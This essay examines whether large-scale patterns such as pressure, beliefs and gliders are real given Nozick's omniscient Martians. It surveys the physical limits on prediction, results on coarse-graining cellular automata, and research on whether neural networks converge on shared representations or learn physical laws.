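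The Martians take the route to a forecast from the previous section that coarse-grains last, $\Phi(E_{\text{micro}}(x))$. They don't need $E_{\text{macro}}$, which would be a theory of how stock markets behave, but they do need the coarse-graining $\Phi$. They need it in the contest too, because "a car stops in the drive" is true of an immense number of different microstates. Finding the pressure of a gas also requires coarse-graining. Ladyman notes that pressure is an average over a volume and a short period of time, so a predictor who had only the microstate at one instant would not yet have the pressure.

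The premise about need is therefore ambiguous. The Martians need nothing large-scale to predict microstates, but they need a large-scale variable to state a prediction about the Dow Jones. Nozick's example sounds impressive because it describes them as predicting the Dow Jones, although their method predicts only microstates.

However, the Martians' need for $\Phi$ comes from the question we ask them, so it doesn't show that $\Phi$ picks out a real pattern. We could also ask them whether the number of molecules in the left half of a box will be odd or even tomorrow. That question contains a coarse-graining too, and they could answer it, but few people would say that the odd-or-even rule picks out a real pattern. Pressure differs because its present value helps to predict its future values, which the Martians could confirm by calculation.

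Someone could also insist that only questions about microstates matter. Peterken (2023), in *The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory*, argues along these lines with a set of noisy pictures modelled on Dennett's frames. On Wallace's version of Dennett's criterion, whether we accept the large checkerboard in the pictures as real depends on how much error we allow. A fundamental theory should allow none, so it will have to describe the pictures at a deeper level and leave the checkerboard out.

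But a description can be exact and still contain the large-scale pattern. In frame B, the bar code pattern and the list of wrong dots together reproduce every dot, and the list is useless without the pattern. Peterken's point applies better to gliders, because the rule for cells predicts every cell exactly and nothing in it corresponds to a glider. The same is true of fluids and beliefs, so the Martians remain a challenge in those cases.

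### Dennett's answer to Churchland

Churchland's expectation that neuroscience would replace folk psychology is a more modest version of the challenge posed by Nozick's hypothetical Martians. Dennett answered that a neural description could predict more and still be too cumbersome to replace folk psychology.

In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett ranks predictions from a system's physical make-up above those from its design, and ranks predictions from its beliefs and desires last. But the better methods are less portable and require an amount of computation that is "usually unbearable". A description that hardly improves on the bit map will therefore persuade few people to abandon the concept of belief, just as few people have stopped believing in tables and chairs because some philosophers told them to.

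*True Believers* gives an example of a prediction the neuroscientists would have to match. Suppose the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like it has ever happened, but anyone can predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet, that the Secretary would be relieved of his duties during an investigation, and that newspapers would print editorials and people would write letters about them. Dennett thinks no practical extension of physics or biology could predict this chain of events.

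This is a reasonable reply to Churchland, though it depends on what neuroscientists find. Dennett admits that they might discover a better general-purpose pattern, and offers to discuss odds with anyone who wants to bet on it. Such a discovery would give people a reason to stop using the old pattern, but his test would not imply that beliefs had never existed. If Brown finds a more accurate pattern than Jones's bar code, Jones's pattern is still shorter than the bit map.

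The reply concerns what limited beings have reason to use, so it doesn't work against the Martians, who can do any amount of computation. Dennett's reply to them concerns what exists. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, he argues, but how well it works is an objective fact.

### Which claims survive unlimited resources

Much of the disagreement about the Martians comes from treating three different claims about a large-scale pattern as one:

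- **Existence.** The pattern exists.
- **Representation.** A predictor must represent the pattern in order to predict correctly.
- **Efficiency.** A predictor must use the pattern in order to predict efficiently.

Using large-scale patterns still makes prediction more efficient, but an unlimited predictor doesn't need the efficiency. Recognising a glider in the Game of Life saves the same number of steps however much memory the predictor has. A predictor that reports only microstates doesn't need to represent large-scale patterns at all. One that answers questions about the Dow Jones must represent them in a weak sense, because it needs a rule for working out the index from the arrangement of printed ink, though not a theory of how the index moves.

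Under Dennett's test, large-scale patterns would still exist if a predictor had unlimited resources, because the length of a description does not depend on anyone's resources. Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on running time, so it already allows for the Martians' unlimited computing power. Closed macro-dynamics do not depend on the predictor either. Where they hold, even a Martian who knows the microstate cannot improve on the large-scale forecast.

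The starting microstate and the laws, which the Martians use to predict, are themselves a compressed description of everything that happens afterwards, and perhaps the shortest one. Dennett requires only that a description be shorter than the bit map, so gases and beliefs can pass too. Petersen counts an object as real only if the best compression of a scene refers to it. If someone extended that requirement to whole histories, and the best compression turned out to be the starting microstate and the laws, nearly every large-scale thing would fail.

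Ladyman and Ross's definition makes existence less secure than Dennett's test does, because it excludes a pattern if some physically possible device could get the same information from another real pattern with less logical depth. Suppose for now that a device like the Martians is physically possible. On the most sensible reading of their economy condition, logical depth is the amount of computation a prediction takes. Predicting from the microstate takes far more computation than predicting from pressure and temperature, so the gas remains real. It also remains real under both of Suñé and Martínez's versions, because only a simpler pattern can disqualify another, and the microstate of a gas is vastly more complex than the gas laws.

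Ladyman and Ross's treatment of the thermostat suggests a harsher standard. They deny that it has beliefs because a physical description predicts its behavior just as well, without checking which description takes less computation. Nozick's Martians can predict people from a physical description, as we can predict thermostats. By the harsher standard, people would have no beliefs if the laws of physics allowed a device that could do what the Martians do. If the laws rule out such a device, this objection to beliefs fails under either standard, and the Martians have no bearing on what exists.

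## What a physically possible predictor can compute

Nozick's Martians start from the exact microstate of the world and calculate everything else. A device made of matter would have to measure that microstate, store it and carry out the calculation while being part of the world it was predicting. Physics limits each of these steps, but some limits rule out much more than others.

### Measurement and storage

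The list of positions and velocities for the sealed box of gas takes up nearly 400 bits per atom. Even a memory that stored one bit in every atom would need almost 400 times as many atoms as the box contains. A predictor might be able to store such a list for one box, but not for the whole world, because its memory would have to be hundreds of times larger than the world containing it.

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, lists finite memory, computing power and bandwidth as limits on any physical agent, and uses Landauer's principle to relate computing to energy. By this principle, erasing one bit releases at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, overwriting the list of atoms once would release about a million joules, as much as a one-kilowatt heater gives off in under 20 minutes. Overwriting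 it five billion times a second, roughly how often an air molecule collides with another, would take a few hundred times as much power as all of humanity uses. But the principle applies only to erasing, and because Newton's laws are reversible, a computer could in principle update the list without erasing anything.

Measurement sets a stricter limit, because in quantum mechanics, the more precisely a particle's position is defined, the less precisely its momentum is. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimate that even with the best compromise between the two uncertainties, a molecule of air could be about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ metres off course when it reaches its next collision. This is some 18 times its radius, so no measurement could establish which molecule it will hit. For larger objects, the uncertainty takes more collisions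 to become decisive, by their estimate about 8 in a game of billiards and 25 on a bumper-car ride.

A gas may not have an exact list of positions and velocities. According to *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics* (2021), a dilute gas whose molecules start out in sharply defined places rapidly becomes "a massively entangled and massively delocalised mess". Its quantum state evolves deterministically, but a predictor could not learn that state by measuring a single gas, because it can be inferred only from the statistics of many identically prepared systems. The state would also be much harder to store than a list of positions and velocities. Even for 300 particles with two possible states each, a general quantum state takes $2^{300}$ numbers to write down, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

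### Chaos and the digits a forecast needs

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An initial error $\varepsilon$ becomes about $e^{\Lambda t}\varepsilon$ after a time $t$, where $\Lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some size $\Delta$, it lasts for

$$t = \frac{1}{\Lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Measuring the starting state to one more digit always extends the prediction by the same amount of time, so the number of digits needed rises in proportion to the time predicted.

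Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, works out an example for air, treating the molecules as hard balls. Suppose the point where two molecules touch is uncertain by a distance $\delta$. The direction in which they bounce off is then uncertain by an angle of about $\delta/d$, where $d$ is the diameter of a molecule. A molecule travels an average distance $l$, the free path, before it collides again, and by then the uncertainty in its position has grown to about

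$$\delta \times \frac{l}{d} \approx \delta \times \frac{10^{-7}\ \text{m}}{3 \times 10^{-10}\ \text{m}} \approx 300\,\delta$$

Some flights are shorter than average and some collisions reduce the error, so Givental cautiously assumes that each collision multiplies the error by 10 instead of 300. He starts with an error of $10^{-35}$ metres, the Planck length, below which many physicists think lengths have no meaning. After 25 collisions the error is about the size of a molecule, so the molecule hits a different neighbour from the one predicted. After 35 collisions the error is about a metre. At five billion collisions a second, 35 collisions take less than $10^{-8}$ seconds.

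Even at the cautious rate, each collision uses up one decimal digit of precision. Predicting the molecules' motion for one second would require about five billion digits for each position in metres, and only the first 35 or so after the decimal point have any physical meaning.

Givental also simulated a ball on a square table, four metres wide, with a round obstacle in the middle. Increasing the obstacle's 1-metre radius by $10^{-35}$ metres visibly changed the ball's path before its 30th bounce off the obstacle. At 20 metres per second, that took 9 seconds. Isolating a system does not help much either. In an example from the physicist Michael Berry, a predictor that ignores the gravity of electrons at the edge of the visible universe can predict only the first several dozen collisions in a fluid of hard balls.

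Many systems are not chaotic. If the frequency of a regular oscillation is uncertain by $10^{-35}$ per second, the error in its predicted phase grows only in proportion to time, and is still negligible after the present age of the universe. Large-scale variables can also remain predictable when the positions of individual molecules are not. A simulation of a gas that starts with slightly wrong positions will soon have nearly every molecule in the wrong place, but it will still give the right pressure. This is because the gas has closed macro-dynamics, whether or not the programmer knows about pressure.

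Some molecular accidents do affect events that people care about. Albrecht and Phillips give the example of a coin toss. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, which they attribute to the random motion of molecules in water and ultimately to quantum uncertainty. In their model, the hand moves at 5 metres per second and gives a coin one centimetre across another 5 metres per second, so the variation in timing changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn. They acknowledge that the model is simplified, but if it is roughly right, even the best physical predictor could give only even odds on heads before the toss.

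### Computational irreducibility

Chaos limits forecasts because the starting state is never known exactly. In the Game of Life it can be known exactly, but a predictor still has to compute what follows. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method of predicting it is much faster than running it. To find the state of such a system after a million ticks, a predictor has to simulate a million ticks or do an equivalent amount of computation.

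Mathematicians have proved that Life is universal, which means that it can emulate any computer. They have proved the same of rule 110, a much simpler system with a single row of cells. Because Life is universal, no algorithm can work out, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out, which is a version of the halting problem. This result concerns the unlimited future and does not by itself show how much work it takes to predict the next million ticks.

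The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in complexity theory, implies that no method can carry out every computation of $t$ steps in a time that grows only with the number of digits in $t$. Life can run any computation with a modest slowdown, so no method can predict every Life pattern that quickly. The theorem does not rule out smaller speedups, or very large ones for particular patterns, such as a lone glider.

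Wolfram's broader claim, that most systems with complex behaviour are irreducible, is a hypothesis based on numerical experiments. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that the definition of irreducibility is also rather loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. They found a limited shortcut even for rule 110. Many sequences of cells cannot arise after the system has run for a while, so a predictor can drop them from its calculations. For blocks of 21 cells, this shrinks the rule table to about 3 per cent of its full size. But at any given block size the saving is a constant factor, so the work still grows with the number of ticks.

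### Coarse-graining the 256 elementary rules

Irreducibility concerns exact prediction, but people usually want to know much less than the state of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore asked whether complex systems have large-scale descriptions that are easier to predict. They studied cellular automata, systems of cells that all follow the same local rule, as in Life. In an elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a row and each is either on or off. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns on or off to each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules.

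The method coarse-grained the row by dividing it into blocks of $N$ cells and replacing each block with a single cell. It succeeded if, for every possible starting row, running the original rule for $N$ ticks and then coarse-graining gave the same result as coarse-graining first and then running a new rule for one tick. This is the condition that defines closed macro-dynamics, with no error allowed.

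Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including some with very complex behaviour, such as rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns. They grouped its cells in threes and counted a group as on only if all three cells were on. The groups then follow rule 128, under which solid blocks of "on" cells shrink steadily from both ends. Changing one cell can have effects that spread without limit through the original row, but if its group stays off, the large-scale description never changes.

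Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a car moves one cell to the right whenever that cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives a new system with three states. Its large-scale patterns correspond to empty road, freely moving traffic and jams.

The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and on-off reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed only because they lacked computing power. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. The earlier exhaustive search had stopped at four. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for those 16 rules. Nobody has proved that these rules have no coarse-graining at any block size.

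The figure of 240 makes useful large-scale descriptions seem more common than they are. Rule 110 coarse-grains to rule 0, which turns every cell off after one tick. A certain sequence of five cells can never arise in rule 110 after the start, so if the new description counts a block as on only when it contains that sequence, every block is off from then on. This description is perfectly predictable but leaves out the moving structures that let rule 110 compute. Many of Song and Grochow's new coarse-grainings lead to rule 0 or to its reverse, rule 255, where every cell is always on. These coarse-grainings are nearly as uninformative as putting every microstate into one macrostate.

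A more informative example is a universal automaton with 14 states per cell, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Their design leaves some entries in the rule table open. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that a cell keeps its state, and found a four-state large-scale description in which nothing ever changes. This description captures three kinds of persistent structure and ignores the rest. A system can therefore be unpredictable in general and still have some large-scale features that are easy to predict. But these may not be the features anyone wants to know about, such as the result of the computation.

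### Predictors inside the world

Even a predictor with perfect measurements, unlimited memory and a computer of any speed would be unable to answer some questions about a world that contained it. David Wolpert proved this in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and gave a simpler version in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

Wolpert represents a predictor by two functions on the set of possible histories of the universe. $X$ gives the question the predictor is considering, and $Y$ gives its answer, yes or no. A predictor can infer a quantity if, for every possible value, there is a way to set up the predictor so that it answers yes if and only if the quantity has that value.

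No predictor can infer everything. In a deterministic world, the states of the universe in which the predictor is answering yes at 11 a.m. lead to a particular set of states at noon. Suppose the predictor is asked early in the morning whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. Its answer at 11 will be wrong either way, because the universe will be inside the set if it answers yes and outside if it answers no.

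This holds even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and even for computers more powerful than any Turing machine. Adding a second predictor to handle the difficult question does not help, because the two together form a larger predictor with another such question.

A second theorem shows that two predictors cannot both infer each other's answers if each can be set up in any way, however the other is set up. Suppose Bob must answer whether Alice will say yes, and Alice must answer whether Bob will say no. If both are right, Bob says yes exactly when Alice does, and Alice says yes exactly when Bob says no, which is impossible. In any group of such predictors, at most one can infer all the others. An earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, extends the argument to control, showing that no machine can reliably bring about every desired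 state in every system it is connected to.

These theorems rule out much less than the limits on measurement do. Wolpert says that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". The question that the predictor cannot answer correctly is about its own answer, and a different predictor may be able to answer it. Under these theorems, a predictor could still be right about every system that its answers do not affect. When a forecast does affect its subject, the forecaster can sometimes account for the effect. Wolpert rejects an older claim that this is impossible, and points out that engineers routinely do it in control theory.

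Ladyman similarly points out that agents cannot include a complete description of themselves in their models, but this limit concerns storage. A memory that is only part of a predictor has fewer possible states than the whole predictor, so it cannot hold a different record for each of the predictor's possible states. A predictor that forecasts itself must therefore use a coarse-grained description of itself, which leaves out some details.

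### Structure relative to a computing budget

All real predictors are computationally bounded, but their limits can differ enormously. A definition of structure that assumes unlimited computation will therefore miss much of what matters to them. The clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random seed into a much longer string that no fast test can distinguish from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

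Suppose a generator stretches a seed of 256 bits to a million bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the result is at most a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator. But an observer who does not know the seed may have to try nearly all $2^{256}$ seeds (about $10^{77}$) to find that short description, and no fast observer can distinguish the string from random noise.

An earlier measure, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, takes such limits into account. Their usable information is the amount by which knowing $X$ improves predictions of $Y$, if the predictor must belong to a given family $V$:

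$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, that any predictor in $V$ can achieve, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the same quantity for predictors given $X$. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, so in Shannon's theory it contains complete information about them. For predictors that cannot factor large numbers, it contains almost no usable information. Factoring the number and writing down the primes makes the information usable. Computation can therefore create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for Shannon information.

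*From Entropy to Epiplexity* raises two problems with this measure. It limits the time needed to use a model but not the time needed to find one, and it measures only how unpredictable the data are, not how much structure a predictor has to learn. Epiplexity is meant to measure that structure. It uses a two-part code, like the sophistication of a string, but allows only models that run within a time limit $T$. Each model $P$ is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible data $X$. The best one is

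$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once we have the program. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity, and the second term for $P^*$ is the time-bounded entropy. The first measures the structure that an observer with this budget can find, and the second measures what still looks random.

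One theorem shows that, for observers limited to polynomial time, a string of $n$ pseudorandom bits has a time-bounded entropy of almost $n$ and an epiplexity close to a small constant. The proof assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved, though most of modern cryptography relies on it. Under a similar assumption, another theorem shows that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This lower bound is very small, so the evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments.

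One experiment trained neural networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 ticks under three of the elementary rules. The final training error indicates the time-bounded entropy. Adding up the error above that final level throughout training gives a rough estimate of epiplexity, which is close to zero for a network that never improves.

| Rule | Behaviour | What the networks learned | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
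|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Nearly everything, quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Seemingly random | Nothing | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex, with moving structures | More and more as training continued | Medium | High |

Rule 30 is also one of the rules that nobody has managed to coarse-grain. Two very different searches for large-scale structure have failed on this rule, although neither failure proves that it has none.

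### What a larger budget changes

Some of what looks random to a predictor becomes predictable when it can compute more. In another experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, networks had to predict a row of 32 cells after four ticks of rule 30, but could not see the first $h$ cells of the starting row. The best possible forecast leaves $h$ bits of uncertainty, one for each hidden cell. Given enough training, the networks reached this limit, but the computing required grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if they were testing all $2^h$ ways to fill in the hidden cells.

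More computing power can also make a large-scale pattern unnecessary. With rule 54, one kind of network predicted the final row directly, and its epiplexity rose with computing power, probably because it was learning about more kinds of moving structure and what happens when they collide. Another kind of network wrote out the intermediate rows. It did worse until computing power reached a certain threshold, then suddenly did better, and the epiplexity of the best model dropped sharply. It had probably learned the simple rule for cells and had enough computing power to apply it at every tick, so it no longer needed the gliders. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* suggests that the Game of Life behaves in the same way, but this remains unproved.

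Natural data usually show the opposite trend, with more computing revealing more structure. The laws of physics might provide a much shorter model of everything, but simulating the world from them would probably take more computing than any physical device could do. For a gas, more computing would not be enough, because within $10^{-8}$ seconds the positions of the molecules depend on digits that no measurement can supply. After that, a predictor can forecast nothing better than large-scale variables and probabilities, however much computing it does.

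A device that knows the exact microstate of a stockbroker is not physically possible, so under Ladyman and Ross's definition the Martians don't count against the reality of beliefs. But physics may well allow a device that measures a brain in great detail and simulates its neurons, and such a device might predict people better than anyone who reasons about what they believe. Whether it could predict people without attributing beliefs to them depends on whether people are more like rule 54, where a predictor with enough resources doesn't need gliders, or more like a gas, where small details soon stop being useful for prediction. The limits on measurement, computing and self-prediction don't settle which of these people are more like.

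## Whether different learners find the same large-scale variables

Any physically possible predictor of a gas soon has to rely on large-scale variables, but two predictors might use different ones. One astronomer can describe an orbit by the planet's position and velocity, another by the shape of its ellipse and the planet's place on it, and their forecasts will be the same. For any choice of measurements, the causal states are the unique coarsest set of states that predicts optimally, which settles part of the question. But real learners don't predict optimally, and they may store far more than those states contain.

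People seem to divide up the world in similar ways. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a few examples. They couldn't do this if they had to consider every conceivable meaning, so they must have largely narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. But people have similar brains and bodies, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds in general.

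### Natural abstractions and natural latents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It says that most details of any part of the world make no difference far away, that a short summary captures the ones that do, and that a wide range of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. This is a claim about the world and learners, so mathematics alone cannot establish it. Wentworth and David Lorell have proved a narrower result about when one learner's variables can be translated into another's.

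Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, a quantity that the learner infers rather than observes. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
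- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$: $H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$, where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains.

For example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the first and last 500 flips. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, each half will contain about 350 heads, give or take 10, so either half gives the bias to within about 2 percentage points. Anyone who counts 350 heads in the first half should expect about 350 in the second. But for someone who already knows the bias, the first half does not help predict the second. The bias therefore satisfies mediation exactly and redundancy approximately.

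No variable satisfies both conditions exactly here. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from either half, but the rounded figure omits a little of what the halves have in common. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also prove their theorems for approximate cases. They calculate the error for a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely beforehand. One batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other has more heads or tails. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins within about 3 percentage points of fair.

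The main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. Suppose Bob's variable satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy. Once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, the two parts are independent, but Alice's variable is still a function of each part alone. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's variable has one possible value for each value of Bob's. If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable when Bob's is known is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy.

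If Alice's variable is natural, it is therefore a function of whatever variable Bob uses to explain the connection. No other kind of variable guarantees this. Bob could use the complete record of the first half, which trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from the first half alone. By the same reasoning, it has to be recoverable from the second half alone. If both learners use natural latents, each variable determines the other, so they differ only in notation.

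Temperature should be approximately natural for two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium, because measuring either region gives nearly the same temperature and chaos makes their other details nearly independent. The parts can also be the same system at different times. If some feature of a system stays fixed while everything else is thoroughly scrambled, that feature is approximately natural for the system's early and late states.

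### Alien concepts

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts, and that Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between the parts. Many pairs of parts have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the parts always satisfy some constraint, such as having equal temperatures, and are otherwise independent.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's without Bob ever having calculated it. For example, Bob still meets every assumption if he memorises the first 500 flips but has no notion of bias. The calculation might even be infeasible, like factoring a very large number.

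Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that learners will use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that a mediating variable can, which should help a system with limited bandwidth. It also contains the most information that a learner can recover from each part, which should help a system with faulty inputs. Both reasons are plausible, but the first gets weaker as memory and bandwidth grow, so the argument is least secure for the most powerful minds.

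In 2022 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an advanced AI would not think in the concepts people use. The general idea is much older. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as a tick's world of heat gradients or a bat's world of echoes. The paper also cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it.

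The main theorem limits how alien a mind's concepts could be. A mind with better instruments might find connections between two regions of a gas that people miss, so its predictions would differ from theirs. But as long as either region alone is enough to work out the temperature, any variable that accounts for the connections between them must determine the temperature. The variable could also contain any other information, and the mind might have a concept of temperature or only concepts from which somebody could calculate it.

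### Comparing representations in neural networks

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, on the way to producing an output. The individual numbers have no fixed meaning, so researchers usually compare two networks by how each arranges the same set of inputs. A common measure finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and calculates the share they have in common.

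Much of this work responds to the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. In their main experiment, which used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, the representations of better language models were more similar to those of vision models.

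The language and vision models compared in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) match much better in which items are alike than in how alike they are. The researchers compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, or 204 pairs, on the same 1,024 items. They measured the overlap of nearest neighbours, and also compared the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. By both measures, all 204 pairs matched more than chance would explain. The researchers then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. When a 10 per cent difference cut the weight to less than 40 per cent, the scores fell to between 35 and 39 per cent of their original level. Some fall was inevitable under such a rule, but the tendency of larger models to match better also weakened as the rule became stricter.

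They corrected for chance with a method from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026). The method repeatedly shuffles the captions and measures how much agreement is left. The correction matters because wider networks look more alike on some measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. The correction reduced the correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular measure of overall similarity, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by nearest neighbours.

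Networks with the same design and the same final training can still represent the same data differently. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting both members of each pair with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then trained on the same mixture of all ten. In 16 pairs, the two networks' accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, at 97 per cent or higher. These pairs still gave different answers for about 3 per cent of the images, and their representations remained measurably different. In five pairs that trained for 50,000 further steps, the difference did not disappear. However, new classifiers trained to identify the digits from each network's representations did almost equally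 well when they had 500 examples of each digit. The networks had therefore kept much the same information about the digits in different forms.

Koepke and colleagues object that the Wikipedia test is too coarse. Among only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In the larger collection, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. But when they counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, agreement between vision and language stayed steady as the collection grew. Longer captions improved agreement on finer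 details, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

This result is mixed for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's hypothesis concerns large-scale summaries, and "car" is closer to one than the pose of a particular car. But Koepke and colleagues note that one would expect broad agreement from models with overlapping training data. Language models learn from human-written text, and several of the vision models in these tests learned from human labels or captions. The models may therefore agree because they have all learned human categories.

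Models of matter depend less on human categories. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took in chemical formulas written as text, and others took in the positions of atoms. The better a materials model predicted energies, the more closely its representations matched those of the best model, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the models received structures very unlike their training data, nearly all of them collapsed onto similar representations that contained little information. Agreement can therefore be a sign that models lack the same information. Training data also affected the representations more than network design did. Two versions of a model called MACE, with very similar designs, had very different representations after one trained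 on small molecules and the other on materials.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that even real convergence would not establish that there is a single underlying reality for networks to converge on. It accepts a more modest reading, that models may converge on the statistical structure of whatever generates their data. This reading is enough for Wentworth's hypothesis, but most of the tests use still pictures and text. Models that sort pictures in the same way might still use different variables to predict what happens next. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly explored whether models agree about how a situation changes when someone acts on it.

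### Orbits without Newton's law

Accurate prediction does not reveal which variables a model uses. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, therefore argue that a claim of emergence in a language model requires evidence of new coarse-grained variables inside the network, as well as success at a task.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with planets. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

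The researchers then checked whether the network had also learned Newton's law of gravity, which makes the force between two bodies proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where the $m$s are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They gave it the correct forces for 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest. It did badly. After further training on 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to describe the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

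$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which leaves out both the distance and the second mass. A comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses led to the correct law every time.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the force on a planet depends on its mass but its path hardly does, so the network could not have worked out the size of the force from the path alone. But this does not explain all the failures. The network failed in the test on our solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces in each orbit, which removes the effect of the masses. It also failed in a version with two bodies of similar mass, where the motion does contain information about both.

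Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest what such networks may learn instead. Networks that predicted moves well tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some of the pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This is a coarse-graining, but it groups positions only by what can happen on the next move, whereas causal states group them by everything that can happen afterwards.

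Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with planets to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the network robust to its own errors. In a simpler setting, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, they also varied how many past positions the network could use. To see which quantities the network represented, they fitted a weighted sum of its internal numbers to each one. The table gives the $R^2$ of each fit.

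| Positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Last 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented the force when its memory was short, as Newton would have, and the ellipse when its memory was long, as Johannes Kepler did before him. The networks had learned the same task from the same kind of data, so the length of memory alone changed which variables stood out. The network with the long memory also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

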